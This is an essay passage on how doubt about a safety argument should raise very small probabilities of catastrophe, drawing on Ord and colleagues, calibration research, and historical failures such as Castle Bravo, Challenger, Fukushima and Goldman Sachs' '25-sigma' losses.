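To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For example, an astronomer working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a theory of gravity. The model applies the theory to this case by specifying where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other planets to include. The calculation then turns the model into a probability. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's theory of gravity is for most asteroids even though it is false.

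If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the theory is inadequate, a one-in-100 chance that the model is, and a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains an error. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 1.1%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the model, so checking the arithmetic again would hardly reduce it.

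The formula treats calculation errors as independent of the other two kinds of flaw. This looks doubtful, because a team that is hurrying, or hoping for a particular answer, may choose a poor model and also skip the checks. But the assumption makes little difference here, since the chance of at least one flaw must lie between 1%, the largest of the three probabilities, and 1.11%, their sum, regardless of how the flaws are related.

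History has examples of all three:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age before anyone knew about radioactive heating.
- **Model:** the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction that produced most of its energy.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Some errors also last a long time. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years before correcting the number to 46. A search routine in the standard library of the Java programming language had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because only very large lists triggered it.

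Long arguments give errors more places to hide. By Ord and colleagues' count, Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets at RHIC needs about 30 steps. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

The argument put the probability of disaster at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed would be about 1.5 million times as large. The risk from a flaw is that 0.3% multiplied by the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that second probability is one in 1,000, the risk is three in a million.

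### Confidence inside and outside an argument

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a blog post by Alexander (2010), makes the same point with an election. Suppose a model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Alexander would be much less sure than that, even with no other information, because more than one such model in a billion will be built on thoroughly confused reasoning, contain a fatal bug, or have its results published with the candidates' figures swapped. He distinguishes the internal level of confidence, which is the model's own figure, from the external level, which is the figure a sensible reader should hold.

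He also suggests that if the argument fails, one should believe whatever one would have believed without it. In an election between two candidates, that might be a 50% chance for each. If the model has a one-in-100 chance of being worthless, the challenger's chance of winning is about 0.5%, or five million times the model's figure.

So an argument someone trusts 99% can lower their probability by a factor of at most about 100, however small the probability it gives. Alexander cites people who used cosmic rays to put the chance of a disaster at the LHC at about one in 10²² or less. Someone who began at one in 1,000 and trusted the cosmic-ray argument 99% should have ended at about one in 100,000. The simple form of that argument did have a gap, the problem of fast black holes.

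Johnson reports an even smaller number from a talk at Oxford by Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on black holes. Mangano said that if the collider could make dangerous black holes, the probability that a particular white dwarf would have survived so long was below 10⁻⁴⁰. This is the probability of the evidence given the danger, not the probability of the danger. Taken at face value, it gives an enormous likelihood ratio in favour of safety. But if the reasoning about white dwarfs has a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, the star's survival is no longer so improbable given the danger, and the ratio falls to about 100.

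Alexander's most extreme case is a creationist who calculated that the probability of a living cell's proteins coming together by chance was 1 in 10 to the power of 4,478,296. The arithmetic may well be right, but the creationist treated that figure as the probability that life arose without God, ignoring the possibility that life began in some way the calculation didn't describe.

Forecasters faced a milder version of his election problem in 2016. Just before that year's American presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. Its post *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* said a more conservative assumption would lower this to about 95%, and warned that probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. Clinton lost. One upset can't show that 98% was wrong, but changing a single assumption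 had at least doubled her chance of losing, and a rival forecast put that chance at 30–40%.

### How often published arguments are wrong

How often journals retract papers is some evidence about P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cokol and colleagues, which found that about one in 16,000 articles had been retracted in a database of biomedical articles from more than 5,000 journals. Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions at the time came from honest error. Serious flaws are probably more common than retractions, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. However, physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

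Smaller mistakes are much more common. In 2004, García-Berthou and Alcaraz checked a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the right dose. Ord and colleagues suggest that risk analysts have more time to check their work and might make one mistake in every 1,000 simple calculations. That is an educated guess, since nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments.

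Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement, and later measurements show whether it was large enough. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) made this comparison for constants such as the speed of light. It used a "surprise index", the share of new results more than 2.3 standard deviations from the earlier value, which should be about 2% if the stated uncertainties are right.

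Two of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples show how far a measurement can be from the true value compared with its stated uncertainty. Robert Millikan's 1912 experiment on the charge of the electron relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be wrong by three standard deviations, which should happen about once in 370 measurements. In the other example, physicists measured how far certain particles depart from a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well with each other, but more accurate later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. If the stated uncertainties had been complete and had followed a normal distribution, the probability of such a large difference would have been about one in 400 billion. Henrion and Fischhoff chose these cases because they were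 striking, so the cases don't give a typical error rate, but they do show that a tiny probability calculated from a stated uncertainty can be wrong by a huge factor even in careful experimental physics.

### How often people are wrong when they are nearly certain

Many near-zero probabilities come from an expert's judgement and have no published calculation behind them. For these, the relevant evidence is how often people are right when they are very confident. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, discusses experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1977. They asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right only about 85–90%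 of the time. Someone who gives odds of 10,000 to 1 should be wrong about once in 10,000 answers, so these people were wrong at least a thousand times as often as their odds implied. Participants were also willing to bet money on their odds.

Experts have also been overconfident about their own subjects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events that the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. More than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

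Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and they were especially prone to false positives, or believing things that weren't true. So overconfident people are sometimes too sure that a danger exists, rather than too quick to dismiss it.

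Weather forecasters are still the usual exception. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts them with Tetlock's experts and argues that nobody can tell how far to trust people who never state their confidence. Someone who says "no danger" can't be scored, and a single forecast of one in a billion is hardly easier to score.

Tetlock's 15% doesn't apply to a collider, because he asked about events that were uncertain enough to be worth forecasting and that nobody could work out from well-tested laws. The people who judged causes of death were relying on memory. Both results are a good reason to distrust an expert who gives a probability of one in a million without any calculation. For a published calculation that other experts have checked, the adjusted retraction rate of between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is a better starting estimate of the chance that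 it is wrong. An unusually simple argument with a very large margin deserves a lower figure, but whoever gives that figure should explain why the argument is so much more reliable than most.

### What happens if the argument fails

P(X | not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and a defender of the experiment may say it is tiny too. Johnson, who is generally critical of CERN, accepts that a mistake in the safety argument wouldn't mean the collider was dangerous. The table shows how much the overall probability of catastrophe depends on P(X | not A), assuming a stated probability of one in a billion and a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument fails.

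| Chance of disaster if the argument fails | Overall probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Doubt about the argument makes no difference in the last row. But to use that row, the defender needs a reason for the one-in-a-billion figure that would still hold if the original argument were wrong.

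Ord and colleagues calculate that if the limit for the LHC is 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. With a limit of ten deaths, which Kent guessed most people would accept, that chance would have to be below about one in 65,000.

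Such an argument isn't out of reach. A dangerous black hole would need extra dimensions, a failure of Hawking radiation and fast growth, and physicists have separate reasons to doubt each of these. Most of those reasons would survive a slip in a calculation about white dwarfs. They might not survive the discovery that physicists have misunderstood gravity. It therefore helps to estimate the chance of disaster separately for each kind of flaw. Here the chances of a flaw are the ones from the earlier example, and the chances of disaster are invented:

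| What is wrong | Chance of the flaw | Chance of disaster given the flaw | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Theory | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |

The theory contributes about nine-tenths of the risk, even though it is the part of the argument least likely to be wrong. Someone who looked only for the most probable flaw would examine the model and overlook the theory.

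Both P(not A) and P(X | not A) depend on what "unsound" means. If it covers any mistake, P(not A) may be above 10%, but most of those mistakes are harmless, so P(X | not A) is very low. If it covers only mistakes that destroy the argument, P(not A) is much lower and P(X | not A) is higher. Either definition works if the analyst uses it for both probabilities. Multiplying the 11% error rate for statistical results, which mostly reflects rounding and copying errors, by the chance of disaster when the argument fails completely will greatly exaggerate the danger.

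Ord and colleagues give RHIC's safety case as an example of a flawed argument. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the case ignored observer selection effects. This shows, as Ord and colleagues say, that experts can miss a gap in an important argument. But the corrected bound was 10⁻¹² a year, lower than Dar and colleagues' original 2 × 10⁻⁹. If Thomas is right that survivors may treat their survival as evidence, the gap was never serious.

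### Lotteries, statues and other objections

A lottery seems to be a counterexample to this. People know that a ticket in a fair lottery with a billion tickets has one chance in a billion of winning, and they don't raise the figure to allow for mistakes about how lotteries work. In the comments on *Advancing Certainty* (2010), an essay by the pseudonymous writer komponisto, one reader proposes that anyone who makes one error in every 100,000 calculations should never give a probability below one in 100,000. Under that rule, many lottery tickets would seem to be worth more than they cost.

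The formula gives a better answer because the floor under a probability is P(not A) multiplied by P(X | not A), which can be far lower than P(not A) alone. If the lottery is crooked, the organisers are no more likely to have fixed it for Bob than for anybody else, so his chance of winning is still about one in a billion and P(not A) makes no difference. A disaster isn't one of a billion equally likely outcomes, so this reasoning doesn't keep its probability low if the argument is wrong. Alexander adds that even the lottery estimate could be too low, because the commissioner might declare everyone a winner and split the prize. He thinks this is probably more likely than one in a billion. If so, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

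Another objection is that the formula applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They accept this and work out the consequences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a stated one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% goes to their own figure of one in a million:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

Even a reader who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore raise the stated figure a hundredfold.

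A more serious worry is that doubt about arguments could inflate any absurd risk. Komponisto thinks people who worry about overconfidence often make the worse mistake of taking a hypothesis seriously without evidence for it. Komponisto writes, "If you're uncertain, there has to be a reason you're uncertain," and a general feeling that humans are fallible doesn't count. Komponisto also rejects the usual test of imagining a million similar statements, because it brings to mind someone who gets tired and slips up, and prefers to imagine putting one's whole model of the world into a computer and letting it produce all the answers. On this view, past failures such as Kelvin's prove little, because scientists have found those mistakes and can avoid repeating them, much as a programmer removes a bug.

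The computer image is less helpful than it looks because, although computers don't get tired, a bug can go unnoticed for nine years, and a mistake in the model will affect every answer that depends on it. The point about Kelvin is also weaker than it seems. A modern physicist may have learned from Kelvin's mistakes, but many earlier scientists learned from their predecessors' mistakes and still made new ones. Past errors in similar arguments are a reason to doubt this one, even for someone who can't identify an error in it.

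Komponisto is right, though, that doubt about a safety argument is no evidence for the particular disaster it was meant to exclude. The discussion below the essay includes the example of a marble statue that waves its hand because its molecules all happen to move the same way. Physicists can calculate that this is extremely improbable, and it would be silly to raise the figure to 1% because people do badly in calibration experiments. Another reader points out that someone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate prank, perhaps with a duplicate statue and a sawn-off arm, which might have had a probability of one in a million.

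Seeing a statue wave is far more probable than its molecules moving together, because the event has other possible causes, such as a prank. For a collider, the equivalent of the prank would be a process that the safety argument got wrong or left out. Unless somebody can describe such a process or give a reason to expect one, P(X | not A) should be low. The formula doesn't raise the estimated risk from dropping a pencil, because the possible mistakes cancel out.

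### Adding a second argument

Nobody can remove every doubt about an argument, but a second argument can cover some of the cases in which the first one fails. In the first example, the stated probability was one in a billion, the argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the chance of disaster if it failed was one in 1,000. Suppose a second, less reliable argument has a one-in-100 chance of failing. Suppose also that the stated probability holds if either argument is sound, and that the chance of disaster is still one in 1,000 if both fail.

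| Second argument | Chance that no argument is sound | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fully independent of the first | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shares one assumption with the first | about 1 in 9,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Always fails when the first fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A fully independent second argument lowers the risk by a factor of about 90, even though it is ten times as likely to fail as the first. In the third row, both arguments share an assumption with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, such as a claim about how gravity behaves at short distances. This assumption accounts for only a tenth of the first argument's chance of failing, but sharing it makes the overall probability ten times as high as with full independence.

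More arguments of the same kind would hardly help. A third argument that was as reliable as the second and relied on the same assumption would lower the overall probability only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. If it didn't rely on that assumption and was otherwise independent, it would lower the probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. An analyst with time for one more argument should therefore choose one with different weaknesses, even if it looks less convincing by itself.

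People can easily mistake agreement among measurements for independence. The six measurements made before 1973, for example, agreed with each other but were apparently all wrong in the same direction.

Ord and colleagues regard the layered 2008 paper on black holes as a good example of combining arguments. They recommend three further checks:

- other researchers should repeat the calculations and build their own models;
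- a "red team" should try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it, with each criticising the other's work;
- if a model also predicts smaller and more common disasters, analysts should compare those predictions with what has happened.

They think such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. This is plausible for calculations. If two teams work separately and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a slip, both will slip only about once in a million times, and even then they are unlikely to get the same wrong answer. It is less plausible for theories, because both teams probably learned their physics from the same textbooks. The third check is useful for asteroids, since small ones hit the Earth often, but there are no small cases of vacuum decay to count.

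### Scoring confidence in engineering

Engineers face a similar problem when they have to show that a railway signal or an aircraft's software is safe. In many industries they write an assurance case, a structured argument from test results and other evidence to a main claim such as "the system is safe". Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in that claim.

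Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of these methods for NASA. They found that nine could give implausible results. The proposers had offered empirical assessments of only two. Most had just worked through an example and obtained a reasonable-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway advised against relying on such scores to approve critical systems until somebody had tested the methods properly.

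Some methods avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one called Baconian probability, which counts how many of the identified doubts the engineers have resolved. A team that has resolved 28 of 30 doubts scores "28 out of 30". This score isn't a 93% probability of safety, and it doesn't cover doubts that nobody raised.

In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for anything that might defeat it, and only then use probability to estimate the remaining doubt. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calculates the probability of the main claim from the probabilities of the claims beneath it. One way is to multiply them. A more cautious way, which works even if the claims are related, is to add up the doubts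 about each claim, as in the 1.11% limit for the three kinds of flaw above.

Neither multiplying the confidence in each claim nor adding up the doubts works well for a large argument. With 200 claims at 99% confidence each, multiplying gives about 13% for the main claim, and adding the doubts leaves no guaranteed confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Their new method distinguishes claims that cover different parts of a system, where a failure in any of them matters, from claims that support the same conclusion in different ways, which can make it more secure. For example, when testing and an automated analysis of the code each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, the chance that both miss it is 1% if they are independent, but up to 10% if they tend to miss the same faults.

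Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, note that the extra work of producing these scores has kept engineers from adopting them, and propose a way to estimate that work before choosing a method. The scores are also still subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly present theirs as judgements that help people compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. A confidence of 99.9% would be impressive for an engineering argument, but it still leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, the same chance that raised the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million.

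Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a number can lead people to overlook better information. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on reassuring estimates of the risk. According to Plous, NASA's official figure was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth flight. If the official figure had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle by then would have been about one in 4,000.

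## Past dismissals that held up and past dismissals that failed

Repeated shuttle flights could show that NASA's figure of one in 100,000 was wrong. Most near-zero probabilities never face a test like that. When someone gives a disaster a near-zero probability and it doesn't happen, the safe outcome is hardly any evidence that the probability was right. It may well have been, but people often conclude that it was from the outcome alone.

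### What would vindicate a tiny probability

Suppose one physicist gives an experiment a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, another gives it one in 1,000, and the laboratory then runs it safely. The first physicist gave this outcome a probability of 0.999999999 and the second gave it 0.999, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.001. An observer who thought the two equally credible should now favour the first by 50.03% to 49.97%. It would take about 700 safe runs to make the ratio 2, and about 6,900 to make it 1,000. A single disaster would have favoured the second physicist by a million to one.

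Enough comparable trials can therefore vindicate a small probability, and later theory or measurement can do so without any trials. The fact that the air did not catch fire in 1945 was only weak evidence that Bethe had been right to dismiss the danger, but later measurements of nitrogen fusion provided strong evidence. Less serious problems are also evidence of how likely a disaster is. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that if the chance of losing a shuttle was not tiny, flights would show faults and near failures well before a disaster.

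When a later discovery confirms that people were right to dismiss a catastrophe, it usually doesn't show that the probability they gave was accurate. If a feared substance turns out not to exist, a person who gave it one chance in a million and a person who gave it one in a trillion were both right to dismiss it, and the discovery doesn't show which of them had better reasons at the time.

### Castle Bravo

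On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the lab's scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it reached 15. Nobody seems to have estimated the probability of an error that large.

The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel. They expected the lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium, to take part in the reaction and the lithium-7, which made up the rest, to do nothing useful. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 and release tritium, which is a fusion fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) attributes the unexpected yield of a later test in the series, Castle Romeo, to the same assumption. Romeo produced 11 megatons, triple the prediction.

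That explanation may be wrong or incomplete. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) noted that the details of the miscalculation were still secret, and simulations at Los Alamos in 2024 suggested that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Koon, another test in the series, yielded only 0.11 megatons, though its designers had expected about one megaton and at least a third of a megaton. Ord and colleagues are probably right to call Bravo a failure of the model, but physicists still disagree about which part of the model failed.

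The designers had also given an upper bound. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that the scientists running the test had asked for the largest possible yield, for safety planning. The answer, which reached them by radio on 18 February, allowed for up to 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told his staff to keep aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. They worked for Los Alamos and a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the test, but they cite the messages. The explosion was more than twice as large as the best estimate but did not exceed the upper bound.

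Bravo's fallout exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation, along with the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Officials blamed a change in the wind, and later accounts blamed the unexpectedly high yield. Kunkle and Ristvet reject both explanations. The winds were within about ten degrees of the forecast, a normal error. A 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's, so Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its predicted yield. The planners had expected dangerous fallout only within a narrow wedge downwind of the explosion, and they required that wedge to contain no inhabited islands.

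If that is right, people usually cite Bravo for the wrong mistake. Even if the designers had fully understood lithium-7 and predicted the yield correctly, the islanders would still have been in the path of the fallout.

### The space shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one launch at one in 100,000. As Feynman pointed out, this meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers put the chance at around one in 100.

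The engineers' figure fitted the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He thought great care might bring the rate below one in 100, but one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed and that, because the shuttle carried a crew, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

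Damage on earlier shuttle flights had also been a warning sign. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The physicists who studied the atmosphere in 1946 had also used the term "safety factor", but they calculated theirs from deliberately unfavourable assumptions, while NASA based its figure on unexplained damage that happened to stop early.

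On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price recounts that their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice. Six months earlier, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe.

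NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The probability of two losses in 135 flights is about 24% if the risk per flight is one in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about one in 1.1 million if it is one in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The record is therefore roughly 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'.

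Even the engineers look optimistic in hindsight. A later NASA analysis, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), put the risk on the first flight at about one in 12 (cited in Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). It found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. At one in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12%. NASA had been moderately lucky, but its officials had taken those flights as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

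A better analysis at the time would have helped, but it would still have understated the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed study just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value, because it would have missed or underrated the dangers that later destroyed the two shuttles.

### Reactor meltdowns

The managers' figure for the shuttle had hardly any analysis behind it. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called the Rasmussen report, was the first full modern attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from its possible causes. It put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

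In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission had tried to get a reassuring figure from operating experience. Reactors had run for so little time that its contractor could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The Rasmussen figure was 40 times lower, so it had to come from a model.

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, the number of reactors multiplied by the years each has operated. At the Rasmussen rate, they should have had 0.75 meltdowns. How badly the estimate did depends on what one counts:

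| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the Rasmussen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a core melt (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Reactors in those accidents, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 900 |
| All accidents that damaged a core | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 800,000 |

The last two rows overstate the failure. One tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, so they were not independent accidents, and core damage includes accidents in which the core does not melt. The study was also about American reactors, which had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the Rasmussen rate, the chance of at least one meltdown over that period was 18%. Reactors worldwide had reached about 20,000 reactor-years by 2025 with no further meltdowns since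 Fukushima, which lowers the rate in the first row to about one in 6,700 reactor-years.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the stated risk. They explain that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, and that those at Chernobyl took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Only Fukushima was a kind of accident the analysts had considered. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted rate, so the study was fairly accurate about the kinds of accident it listed, and most of its error came from kinds it left out.

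An official review criticized WASH-1400, a study that estimated the probability of a reactor core melt, for greatly understating its own uncertainty. In 1981, two years after Three Mile Island and five years before Chernobyl, a paper also titled *WASH-1400* compared the study's prediction with operating experience and concluded that the core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

Manufacturers now give much lower figures for new designs. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page from an anti-nuclear group, quotes one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for one design and one in two million for another. New reactors may well be safer, but operating experience can't confirm those figures. By the rule of three, supporting the first figure would take almost five million accident-free reactor-years, which the world's 440 or so reactors would need about 11,000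 years to accumulate.

### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

Benjamin and colleagues class Fukushima as a known risk, though they acknowledge that some would call it an underrated one. The history of the tsunami estimates suggests those people are right.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant, worked with wave heights rather than probabilities. When it applied to build the plant in 1966, it assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port six years earlier. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site to about 15 metres and disabled almost all the emergency generators.

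The company's figures relied on a few centuries of written records and on assumptions about which stretches of the sea floor could rupture. They left out an earthquake as big as the one that happened, despite hints of the danger. In 2002 a government committee warned that a tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 the company's engineers applied that warning to the plant and calculated a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and did not build new defences in the meantime. Geologists had also found sand carried far inland by a huge tsunami in 869, and the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura raised this with a regulatory panel in 2009.

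One such wave in about 1,100 years suggests a risk of very roughly one in 1,000 a year, or about 4% over a plant's 40-year life. The company calculated that a repeat of the 869 tsunami would reach about nine metres, which would not have reached the reactor buildings but would have flooded the cooling pumps on the shore. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, and Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2002 forecast was reliable enough that executives should have acted on it. But even a one-in-ten chance that the forecast was right would have been enough to rule out a near-zero probability.

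### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of its funds by saying the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." The standard deviation measures how much daily results usually vary. Commentators took him to mean an event expected once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how rare such a loss would be if daily results followed the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

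| Size of the loss | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years |
| 7 sigma | 3 billion years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The last row means a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ on any one day. One figure in the paper is a hundred times too high because a percentage was read as a probability, but the error makes no difference here. One of the programs that Dowd and colleagues used gave a probability of exactly zero for any event of nine sigma or more. A risk manager who relied on it would have broken Cromwell's rule without choosing to assign a probability of zero.

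Goldman Sachs was almost certainly not that unlucky. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses an earlier case, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998 after what at least two of its partners called a ten-sigma event. The book questions whether the event was really that rare or the bell curve was the wrong model. Under the bell curve, the chance of a loss that large is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Suppose an investor had been 99.9999% sure that the bell curve was right, and thought such a loss had only a one-in-a-million chance even if the curve was wrong. After the loss, the investor should give the bell curve a probability of less than one in 100 billion.

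Some people defend the banks by saying that real losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme days are much more common than the bell curve implies. Dowd and colleagues call this true but irrelevant, because a probability of 10⁻³⁶ would be just as hopeless as 10⁻¹³⁶, but they seem to underestimate how much difference fat tails can make. Under a standard fat-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), a 25-sigma loss comes about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be surprising unless bad days cluster, as they tend to in a crisis. Fat tails are still a poor excuse for the banks, because their models had left out the feature of markets that mattered most.

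### Kelvin and Rutherford

Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford made two of the best-known mistakes in this area, though neither was estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Each was confident about a scientific question, had good evidence, and turned out to be wrong.

Kelvin knew that rock gets hotter with depth, which meant the Earth must be losing heat. He assumed it had started out molten and calculated how long it would have taken to cool to its present state. He arrived at 20 to 40 million years, according to Ord and colleagues. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years, over a hundred times his upper limit.

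Kelvin could not have known about radioactive heating, but his model also had a flaw that people could have found at the time. In 1895 John Perry, his former assistant, showed that if heat moved through the Earth's interior more easily than Kelvin assumed, the Earth could be billions of years old. Some later geophysicists think this flaw mattered more than the missing radioactivity. Geologists had also been saying that the rocks they studied needed far more time. Kelvin had been more careful in 1862, when he qualified his estimate of the Sun's age by allowing for sources of heat that nobody yet knew about.

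Rutherford, who had helped to explain radioactivity, made his own mistake in September 1933, when he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used much more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon realized that if a neutron could split an atom that then released two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. Physicists achieved such a reaction in Chicago in 1942, and the first atomic bombs followed less than three years later.

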